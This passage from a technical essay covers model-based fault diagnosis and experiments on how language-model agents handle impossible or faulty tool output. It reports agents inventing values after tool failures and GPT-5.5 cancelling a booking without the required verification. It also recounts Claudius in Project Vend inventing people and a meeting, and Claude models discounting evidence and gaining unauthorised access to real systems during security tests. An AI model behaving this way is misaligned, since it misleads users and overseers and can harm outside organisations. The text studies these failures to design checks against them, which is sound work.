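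A more systematic approach is to list every assumption behind a prediction and work out which ones could be false given the evidence. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gives a general method that needs a description of the system, a list of components that might be faulty, and the observations. De Kleer and Williams (1987) independently developed the same idea in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* and built a program that uses it. They note that a "component" can also be a process or a step in an inference, so the method works for beliefs as well as hardware.

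Suppose an agent looks after a water tank with a valve in its only outlet pipe. It ordered the valve to close an hour ago, and it now holds four beliefs:

- V: the valve is closed.
- T: the tank does not leak.
- L: the level sensor is accurate.
- F: the flow meter in the outlet pipe is accurate.

Since the order, the level reading has fallen from 80 litres to 60, but the flow meter has read zero throughout. If V, T and L were all true, no water could have escaped and the level sensor would still read 80. If T, L and F were all true, 20 litres would have left without leaking or passing through the meter, which is impossible.

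The sets {V, T, L} and {T, L, F} are conflict sets, meaning that their members cannot all be true given the observations. Formally, C is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ C}

is inconsistent. Here SD is the description of the system, OBS is the set of observations, and ¬AB(c) means that c is not abnormal.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. It is minimal if leaving out any member would miss a conflict set. Reiter proves that the diagnoses, meaning the smallest sets of faults that remove the contradiction, are exactly the minimal hitting sets. For the tank they are

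{T}, {L} and {V, F}

So either the tank is leaking, the level sensor is wrong, or the valve is open and the flow meter is not detecting the flow. An open valve alone would not explain the readings, because a working meter would have registered the water.

Reiter's procedure finds these diagnoses without trying all 16 combinations of beliefs. It starts with one conflict set, say {V, T, L}, and gives up one member at a time. Giving up T alone or L alone removes the contradiction, so each is a diagnosis. Giving up V alone does not, because T, L and F still contradict the readings, so the program must also give up one of those. T and L are already diagnoses on their own, so the remaining diagnosis is {V, F}. Reiter's published version could miss some diagnoses, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected it.

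The same method works for the drone's altitude sources. The two large differences give the conflict sets {A, B} and {B, C}, whose minimal hitting sets are {B} and {A, C}. A faulty map would affect A and C but not B.

### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

NASA tested automatic diagnosis in space in May 1999. A program called Remote Agent controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Remote Agent made plans, carried them out, and used a diagnosis program called Livingstone to work out the state of the equipment.

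Williams and Nayak (1996) describe in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* how Livingstone represents each component as a set of modes, each with its own rules. For example, the electronics that drive a valve can be on, off, permanently failed, or failed in a way that a reset can fix. They pass an "open" command to the valve when they are on and pass nothing when they are off. Livingstone keeps track of the commands and looks for a combination of modes whose rules agree with the sensor readings, using conflicts to skip combinations that cannot work. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) point out in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the spacecraft therefore does not need a sensor for every part.

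A model of how parts fail can rule out diagnoses. If the tank's level sensor can fail only by freezing at its last value, a sensor failure cannot explain a falling reading, so {L} is no longer possible. But that conclusion is wrong if the sensor can also fail in a way nobody listed. Livingstone's models therefore also allow for unknown failures. Williams and Nayak used rough categories in these models instead of exact numbers, so that small errors in the model would be less likely to cause a false diagnosis. However, a slow drift may stay within one category and go undetected.

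The flight test used four simulated faults, which looked real to Remote Agent. In one, the camera's power switch was stuck on, so the program had to make a new plan with the camera running. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Remote Agent responded correctly to all four faults. It correctly distinguished a faulty device from a faulty sensor, and when a thruster was stuck off, it switched to another set of thrusters.

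A real fault, a bug in the part of Remote Agent that carried out plans, also interrupted the first run after it had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team prepared a six-hour run, which met the remaining objectives a little over two days later. All of Remote Agent ran on a 20 MHz processor with 32 megabytes of memory, so this kind of diagnosis does not need a powerful computer. But engineers chose the four test faults beforehand, so the tests are weak evidence that it can handle unexpected ones. Reiter acknowledges a related limit of his theory, which requires a fixed list of the components that might fail.

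Engineers are still developing such programs. MONSID, a newer one, removes the rules for one component at a time and checks whether the contradiction disappears. In the tank example, removing the rules for either T or L would make it disappear, but removing only those for V or only those for F would not. JPL researchers have proposed testing MONSID cheaply by combining it with a spacecraft simulator.

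### Choosing between the remaining diagnoses

The simplest way to choose is to prefer the diagnosis with the fewest faults. For the tank, this favours a leak or a bad level sensor over a valve and a meter that failed together. The rule is sensible when faults are rare and independent. But it would have misled anyone diagnosing Hitomi's break-up, which required both a false bias estimate and incorrect thruster settings.

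De Kleer and Williams use the failure rate of each part instead. They assume that parts fail independently, so the initial probability of a diagnosis is the probability that all the parts in it fail, multiplied by the probability that all the others work. Suppose the chance of a leak is 1%, of a bad level sensor 2%, and of a bad valve or a bad meter 5% each. The probability of a leak alone is then

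0.01 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0088

The same calculation gives 0.0179 for the level sensor and 0.0024 for the valve and meter together. If all three diagnoses explain the readings equally well, and larger combinations of faults are negligible, dividing each figure by the total gives probabilities of 30% for the leak, 61% for the level sensor and 8% for the valve and meter together.

These figures change if the valve and meter share a power supply. Suppose the supply has a 2% chance of failing, and that without power the valve opens and the meter reads zero. A fault in both the valve and the meter then goes from the least likely diagnosis to the most likely, at 45%, compared with 37% for the level sensor and 18% for the leak. De Kleer and Williams say their method could handle dependent faults, but only with a great deal of data.

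Past failures can also lead an agent to blame the wrong source for an error. On Hitomi, the error was in the bias that the software had calculated. A star tracker was the obvious suspect in a disagreement, because the trackers were a new design and had already had problems 19 times in orbit. JAXA concluded that the gyroscopes were very unlikely to be faulty either. An agent therefore has to consider errors in its own estimates as well as in its instruments.

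The most reliable way to choose is to make another measurement. De Kleer and Williams pick the one that should leave the least uncertainty about the diagnosis. If every diagnosis predicts a definite result, this is the measurement whose result is hardest to predict. Its expected information, in bits, is

I = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of result k. With the original figures, weighing the tank has a 61% chance of showing no loss of water, which would mean that the level sensor is wrong, and a 39% chance of showing a loss. That gives 0.96 bits. Looking for a leak gives 0.89 bits, and checking the valve only 0.41. The agent should weigh the tank first, provided that all three checks cost about the same.

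The scale could be wrong too. Suppose it shows that 20 kg of water has gone. If the agent trusts the scale completely, it no longer suspects the level sensor. If it treats the scale's accuracy as another belief, S, the diagnoses become {T}, {V, F} and {L, S}, so the level sensor can be wrong only if the scale is wrong as well. Reiter proves more generally that if every existing diagnosis predicts whether a measurement will give a certain result, and the measurement gives it, any new diagnosis consists of one that the result ruled out plus at least one more belief.

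De Kleer and Williams show that stopping measurements too early can mislead. Their example circuit has three multipliers and two adders, each with a 1% chance of being faulty. One multiplier produces a result that is 2 too low, and one adder produces a result that is 2 too high, so the circuit's second output is correct by accident. After three measurements, the program gives a 94.2% probability that the other adder is the only faulty part, although that adder is working. The next measurement shows that a multiplier is faulty, and one more raises the probability of the correct pair to 97.0%. They chose an unusual fault, and 94.2% was reasonable given the evidence at that point, but an engineer who stopped there would have replaced a working part.

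### When there is no time for a diagnosis

A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of equally likely diagnoses, so telling eight apart takes at least three tests. If each test takes ten seconds, a lander with only 20 seconds left cannot finish them. Sometimes no useful test exists. In the circuit example, the program had measured every point and still could not determine whether the remaining three parts were working.

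Computing the diagnoses can also take too long. Siddiqi and Huang note that the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, and 30 components allow more than a billion combinations of working and faulty parts. Earlier methods that find the best diagnoses without missing any can also need an exponential amount of memory, so *RBF-HS* (Rodler, 2020) proposes a search that needs less. Reiter's procedure can save time by looking only for single faults, but in the tank example it would then miss {V, F}.

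An agent can stop looking for the cause if every remaining diagnosis calls for the same action. For example, pumping the water into a spare tank would save it whether the cause is a leak or an open valve, and would do little harm if only the level sensor were wrong. A spacecraft's safe mode can work the same way. But the action must not depend on a belief still in doubt, so the pump should not rely on the suspect level sensor to detect when the tank is empty.

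## How often language-model agents notice impossible information

Engineers must write a spacecraft's checks in advance, one constraint at a time. A language-model agent might need fewer checks, because it may recognise from a tool's output, without a special rule, that a 50-litre tank cannot hold 60 litres. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often agents notice such impossible values. In most, researchers changed a tool's output and recorded what the agent did next.

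### Error messages and wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave agents 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a travel booking service, a file system and the controls of a car. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong once. The call timed out, the tool had disappeared, a parameter had a new name, or the tool returned a wrong value in the correct format. The wrong value might be a number shifted by 20 to 60%, or a list with one item missing. Only the wrong values came without an error message.

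The experiment used three model families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3), with one version of each that reasons at length before acting and one that does not. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, leaving out those in which the agent never made the call that was due to fail. Another language model then read the call, the result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether there had been a fault.

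| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the timeout, the missing tool and the renamed parameter were within half a point of each other, although each problem requires a different response. This suggests that agents mainly react to the error message itself.

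The 58.8% figure covers wrong values that varied widely in how hard they were to notice. Some contradicted something the agent already knew, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. But if software changes a price from 100 to 130, the conversation may contain nothing that would let an agent notice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents miss values that are strictly impossible.

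The 26.8% figure for correct results covers only calls that succeeded. Kraishan excluded trials that had no injected fault but still contained a real error, such as a failed login. Agents rightly treated 90% of those as problems. Some of the remaining alarms may be the judge's mistakes, since its labels matched a human reader's in 86% of the trials they both labelled.

### How many of the alarms would be true

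Suppose a developer used these reactions as an alarm, and 1 tool result in 100 was wrong. Out of 10,000 results, 100 would be wrong, and the agent would flag 59 of them. It would also flag 2,653 of the 9,900 correct ones. The probability that a flagged result is really wrong is

P(wrong | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.588) / (0.01 × 0.588 + 0.99 × 0.268) ≈ 0.022

so only about 2% of the alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the agent could flag no more than about 0.6% of correct results. The absence of an alarm would not be very informative either, as it would lower the chance that a result is wrong from 1% to 0.57%.

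The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common wrong results are. If 1 in 10 results were wrong, about 20% of the alarms would be true. The rate of wrong results varies between services, but such faults do occur outside experiments. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one mistaken request without reporting an error, for example by ignoring a filter with a slightly wrong name. One returned a count 691 times too large.

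This many false alarms are acceptable only if responding to each one takes little effort. Repeating 2,700 queries to catch 59 errors may be worthwhile, but asking a person 2,700 times would not be.

### Answers that no tool supplied

An agent that misses or ignores a fault may give the user an invented answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values that it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance or a patient's blood test result. No call to the tool returned a usable value, so the only truthful response was to report that the lookup had failed.

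Under a prompt like those used in commercial products, 14.1% of 688 answers were untrue. All but one of these gave a value that the tool's response did not support. The other withheld the value but gave a false reason for doing so. The rate depended mostly on what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Untrue answers |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
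| An empty result | 8.1% |
| Data without the required field | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |

Some of these failures are simple type errors, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". The model sometimes reported such text to the user as the balance, or made up a normal-looking amount. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of gpt-oss also gave unsupported values.

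In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents on longer tasks with real files and databases. They ran DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 through 2,100 trials with faults. The agents ended 17.3% of the trials by stating a wrong answer as fact, with rates ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama. When a tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38.3%. In one trial, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

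Cut-off responses did little harm in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues because they left the agent with no value to report. A sales table with half its rows missing is more dangerous because its total still looks plausible. In 91% of the trials that returned incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would have returned damaged data again, so the agent needed a different test, such as comparing the row count with the expected count.

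### Paired tasks and a walk at 42 km/h

Every tool in Sethi and colleagues' test failed, so an agent that always reported a failure would get a perfect score. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by testing agents on pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair use the same simulated environment but differ in one detail, so that the agent should do what the user asks in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other. For example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the first version, the file and the official register both give the year as 2024, but in the second, the register gives it as 2025.

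The agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly. If it ignored the details and simply acted with probability p, it would pass a pair with probability

p(1 − p) ≤ ¼

so guessing earns at most 25%, while always acting or always refusing earns nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. Models were much better at completing the tasks they should complete (80.6%) than at stopping when they should (59.1%).

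Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average score of 28%. Individual models ranged from 15.4% for GPT-5.1 to 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Agents did best when a tool they needed was missing, with an average of 67%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between these two categories is large.

In one of the conflicting-evidence tasks, the agent had to match peaks in a user's heart rate with location records and symptoms. Two of the location records implied the impossible walk of 7 km in ten minutes, or 42 km/h. None of the ten models the paper lists for this case, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised the problem. Some called a verification tool that compared only the timestamps, and took a passing result as proof that the data were sound. Gemini 3 Flash told the user that the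 timestamps were "in full alignment", which was true but had nothing to do with the distance.

Other models described the user as "likely in transit". This could be right, because 42 km/h is an ordinary speed for a car, and the records are impossible only if the user was on foot. But the agent had to report verified findings about the user's heart rate, and a car journey would change what those findings mean. It should at least have told the user that the records implied a car journey. A rate check with a walking speed limit would have flagged the two records without any judgement from the model.

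### Failing to notice, and noticing but carrying on

The models that wrote "likely in transit" had apparently noticed the distance and explained it away, while those that relied on the timestamp tool may never have considered it. Agents that miss such a problem need better evidence or a separate check, but those that notice it and carry on need a rule about what to do next.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate these cases in the tasks where only a tool revealed the problem. In 74% of the failures, the agent went ahead after the evidence had appeared in a tool result. In 23%, the evidence never appeared, usually because the agent had not looked for it. In the other 3%, the agent acted before it could have seen the evidence. The researchers conclude that agents mostly fail to comply with a warning they have seen. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the 74% includes every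 failure in which the evidence was somewhere in the text the model received, whether or not the model noticed it. In the heart-rate task, the two locations were also in the text, and some models showed no sign of having compared them.

In one trial, the user told the agent not to cancel a booking unless a tool had verified the traveller, but the tool was broken. GPT-5.5 called the tool five times, got an error each time, and cancelled the booking anyway. GPT-5 got four errors and refused to cancel. In another trial, GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it for the user.

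Dip and colleagues provide the best measurement of how often agents carry on after a warning. They asked seven open-weight models how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue's server had a fault, such as ignoring one of the conditions, but returned a normal-looking number. With no help, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the trials. The server never showed them the records, so they could hardly have noticed the fault from the number alone. To detect it, an agent had to run extra queries and check whether the counts added up as they should.

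The researchers then gave the results of such queries to a second model, which flagged 82.4% of the faulty trials. When the second model gave its verdict to the agent as advice, the agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged trials. In a related test with a plain warning, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, which shows that many of the agents noticed it but still gave the number.

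One reason was that nothing in the prompt allowed them to do otherwise. When agents received a warning, adding a short statement that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without a warning, the same statement had almost no effect, because the agents had no reason to doubt the count.

Dip and colleagues also tested three newer models from OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of faulty trials that ended in a wrong count.

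| Model | No help | Warning | Warning and permission not to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most wrong answers without help and the fewest after a warning. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will respond to a warning from how often it answers wrongly without one. On tasks without any fault, the warnings also lowered the three models' average share of correct answers from 92.1% to 71.8%, or to 78.7% when combined with permission. These are the newest models in any of the experiments described here, but stronger ones have come out since, so current rates may differ.

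### Instructions and reasoning

Telling the agent to be careful, the simplest remedy, made no real difference in Kraishan's trials with both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Kraishan added a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. The rate of noticing wrong values was 60.6% without this line and 59.6% with it.

This seems to contradict an earlier result. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues gave language models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers, and a short warning that the tool might be faulty helped the models catch the errors. Kraishan points out that those models only had to judge a single output when asked, while an agent has to notice the error in the middle of a task. The wording also differed, and a warning that a tool may be broken gives a model more reason for doubt than a request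 to check. But when Dip and colleagues added a checklist based on the 2024 work to their catalogue tasks, 72.3% of the answers were still wrong, compared with 74.0% without it.

Telling agents to be honest has a similar limit. Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. The instruction reduced invented answers from 15% to 6% when the system had denied access to a file, but not when the data were incomplete (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows doesn't recognize that its answer violates the instruction.

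Sethi and colleagues got much better results with a more specific instruction. It required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. Untrue answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction also helped when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three widely used agent frameworks. However, every tool call in the experiment had failed, so the results don't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

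When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the extra queries themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models had probably begun to refuse almost everything.

Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a method from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of tasks requiring a stop on which the agent stopped, and F is the share of tasks requiring action on which it stopped. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A more cautious agent has a higher H and F, which can leave d′ unchanged. An agent has a higher d′ only if it is better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Kraishan's rates give a d′ of about 2.0 for error messages and 0.8 for wrong values.

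The researchers added a strict policy to the prompt, telling agents to refuse or ask if a request was unclear or tool results contradicted it. For Gemini 3 Flash, d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 and the score on paired tasks rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. But the same policy lowered the paired score of Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, from 59.1% to 51.2%. Claude stopped more often when it should have, but it completed only 56% of the tasks it should have completed, down from 76%, and its d′ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77.

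The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan compared the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of each model on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning versions treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often. The difference was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, while for DeepSeek it could be due to chance. The reasoning versions also changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but were no more likely to complete the task as they would have without the fault. By contrast, when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out reasoning before each action, invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

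Kaynar and colleagues removed all written reasoning, while the non-reasoning versions in Kraishan's trials could still comment on a result before the next step. A short comment may be enough to catch some errors, and longer reasoning may add little. Kraishan's measure may also be biased against reasoning models, because Kraishan counted an agent as not noticing a fault if it noticed the fault but didn't mention it in its message.

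### Disagreement between repeated runs

A developer can also look for doubt in an agent's behaviour. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may take different steps and reach different answers when it repeats a task. Aman Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether such disagreement is a sign of error. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search a set of articles. For k runs, the agreement score is

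s = (number of runs that gave the most common answer) / k

so if seven runs out of ten give the same answer, s is 0.7.

Mehta also compared the steps the agents took. When the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, accuracy was between 82% and 87%, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was between 41% and 65%. Measures of disagreement detected wrong answers with a score of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a comparison of three of the models on 100 questions, disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, while the models' stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to guessing.

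Part of this effect comes from question difficulty, because hard questions produce both more disagreement and more mistakes. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Disagreement is still useful for deciding when to answer, since a developer rarely knows in advance which questions are hard. When the agent answered only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the models, to about 88%, but they answered only 54 to 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

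Repeated runs can't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time. On 5.5 to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs hardly varied but the majority answer was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. Tan and colleagues found the same limit when they asked models a question many times.

Mehta's tools worked correctly, so the experiment measures errors that the agents made themselves. If a faulty tool returned the same wrong number to every run, the runs would agree. Dip and colleagues sent every call to their faulty catalogue twice, and 74.4% of the answers were still wrong. Repeating a call can also do damage if the call changes something, and in the same study, sending calls twice repeated a booking, payment or message more than two times per run on average. Three runs also cost three times as much as one, so the method suits tasks that only read information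 and whose answer matters.

### A shopkeeper with a blazer

Agents in real use can also form impossible beliefs even when no tool is faulty. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and managed the stock.

According to The Decoder, Claudius referred on 31 March to a deal with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic called the episode a "strange identity crisis" in a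 follow-up that December.

A language model has no body, so it cannot wear a blazer or sign a contract in person. Claudius did not raise this contradiction itself. PC Gamer reports that when Anthropic staff told Claudius it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team. It then described a meeting with that team that never took place. Claudius said someone there had told it that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human.

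Claudius then went back to running the shop. The invented meeting explained why a language model had claimed to be human, which removed the contradiction. But Claudius had replaced an impossible belief with a coherent false one, which is harder to detect. A meeting with the security team is an ordinary event, so disproving this one would require asking the team or checking its calendar. An agent that explains its own error should therefore have to support the explanation with a record from outside its own notes.

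This single episode with an early 2025 model isn't enough to estimate how often such beliefs occur. It does show that an agent can hold one for a day or more while dealing with suppliers and customers.

### Models that discounted signs of reality

More capable models have acted on a false belief with worse consequences. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

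The people who set up the test gave the models the false belief, so it was reasonable for the models to start with it. But evidence accumulated that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has also given the evaluation group METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation.

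Invented numbers can show why it matters how an agent weighs such evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that its surroundings are real, and then sees something 100 times more likely in the real world than in a simulation. The new probability is

(0.001 × 100) / (0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The agent should stop and ask whoever runs the test, even though a simulation is still by far the more likely explanation. An agent that acts on the most likely explanation will carry on and accept a 9% chance of breaking into a real organisation's systems, which is far too high for a test exercise.

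## Building belief checks into language-model agents

Language-model agents often miss impossible values, and some carry on after noticing one, so a developer has to build checks around the model. The agent first writes its beliefs in a form that a program can read, and ordinary code tests them against rules that must always hold. Since a false belief can satisfy every rule, the code also compares the beliefs with records that the agent did not write.

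### Writing the beliefs down

Luo and colleagues built a system called Progression of States, in which the agent acts on a written belief state instead of its growing transcript. The belief state lists the objects that matter to the task, the condition of each, and how they relate. Each condition and relation is listed with its source, the agent's confidence in it and any supporting evidence. The system also lists what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to change. For a robot heating a mug, the first list might include "where is the mug?" and the second "the mug is not in the microwave".

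After each action, the agent drafts an update to its beliefs. A validator checks whether the changed entries contradict each other or what the agent has observed. The agent considers the validator's objections and revises the draft before choosing its next action. The validator is the same language model as the agent, but it has a narrower job.

To measure what the validator contributes, Luo and colleagues removed it. The table shows how many percentage points of task success each model lost.

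| Type of task | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text simulation | 14.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Office work with software tools | 11.8 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Finding faults in computer services | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The household benchmark has only 134 tasks, so a loss of 2.2 points amounts to three tasks and could be due to chance. The validator helped most in tasks where the agent's actions kept changing the world. It made almost no difference in medical diagnosis, where the agent often had the correct information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

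When Qwen3.7-Plus diagnosed computer faults, the full system used about five times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an agent that only kept its transcript. The validator alone used 46% of the full system's tokens.

A written belief state also lets software detect that an agent is stuck. An agent can repeat a useless search for hours without ever contradicting itself, so a consistency check will not notice. Luo and colleagues calculate a health score over the last eight steps:

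H = 1 − p · max(S, R)

Here p is the share of open requirements that stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the agent's picture of the world repeated. The system raises an alarm when H is 0.25 or less. If the agent's only open requirement stays open and seven of the eight steps bring no progress, H is at most 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, so the system raises an alarm. If half the steps bring progress and nothing repeats, H is 0.5 and there is no alarm.

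*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. One writes short claims about the surroundings and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions based on the goal, the claims and the latest observation, without access to the earlier history. The researchers trained both models together on text adventure games, rewarding the first for claims that were consistent, matched the true state of the game and helped the agent succeed.

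With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the agent completed 79.3% of its games, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative, but it did worse on cooking games (69.0% against 75.5%). The labels also became more accurate as the agent saw more of each game. A developer could use such labels in a check, for example by allowing a payment only if every belief behind it is labeled "confirmed". But during training, a program could look up the true state of the game, which isn't available in most real tasks.

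### Whether written beliefs drive the agent's actions

Checking an agent's written beliefs helps only if the agent acts on them. In Agent-BRACE, the model that chooses actions receives little besides the written claims. In most other agents, one model does everything and may act on information it never wrote down.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. They asked about the wall in a separate run, so the model may not have worked out the answer while choosing its move.

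They also measured the problem over 3,194 decisions with a quantity called the belief-action gap:

R = max E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here a is the action the agent took, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ it could have taken. The function g, which the researchers inferred from the agent's choices, is the value the agent seems to place on the result of an action in state s. E is the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities that a probe reads from the agent's activations.

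Suppose the probe gives a 90% chance that the key is just above the agent and a 10% chance that it is just below. If reaching the key is worth 1 and anything else 0, moving up has an expected value of 0.9 and moving down 0.1. If the agent moves down, the gap between the best move's expected value and that of its chosen move is 0.8.

When the model reasoned before acting, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. These figures are rough because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the agent's actions in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

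The experiment gives one good reason to write beliefs down. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with text from a different decision, its choice followed the new text, while editing its activations had little effect. But the model's preference usually settled about halfway through its reasoning, long before it stated a choice, so a developer should give the agent its corrected beliefs before it starts to reason about what to do.

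Beliefs need named fields because software can misread ordinary prose. A program can test "refunded: 60 euros" but not "we've already sent back most of it". *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions that agents stated with the actions they took. When software extracted the decisions from prose, the two seemed to differ in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. When the agents put the decision in a marked field, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from misreading the prose. The result shows that agents carry out the decisions they state, but not that their stated reasons led to those decisions.

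### Reading beliefs from hidden states

In principle, a monitor could read the model's activations instead of its text. Vafa and colleagues (2024) show both the promise and the difficulty of this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained language models on lists of turns from Manhattan taxi rides, and the most accurate one chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible roads, such as streets labelled north-west that ran east. They concluded that the model had no coherent map.

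However, they had drawn the map from the model's output, not its activations. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the model trained on random routes and found a largely correct map. For 99.4% of intersections, the model's internal representation gave exactly the right set of legal moves. The model also used this map. When the researchers edited its activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the model could drive from the new position to the destination.

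The model's map was good, but it made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On journeys much longer than those in its training, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and interference from other patterns made the model act partly as if the taxi were elsewhere. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely.

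In 24% of the illegal moves, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal. In those cases, a monitor that read only the strongest signal would have reported a true belief just before an impossible turn. A few lines of code with a street map would have rejected the turn. Like Balcells and colleagues, the researchers needed the right answers to find the patterns, so checking the written beliefs and the proposed action is usually more practical.

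### Turning invariants into code

Suppose a customer paid €80 for an order, and an agent's records show refunds of €60 and €50. Each refund is smaller than the payment, so a check on single refunds passes both. The invariant has to cover the total:

```
paid = 8000                    # in cents
refunds = [6000, 5000]
assert sum(refunds) <= paid    # fails: 11000 > 8000
```

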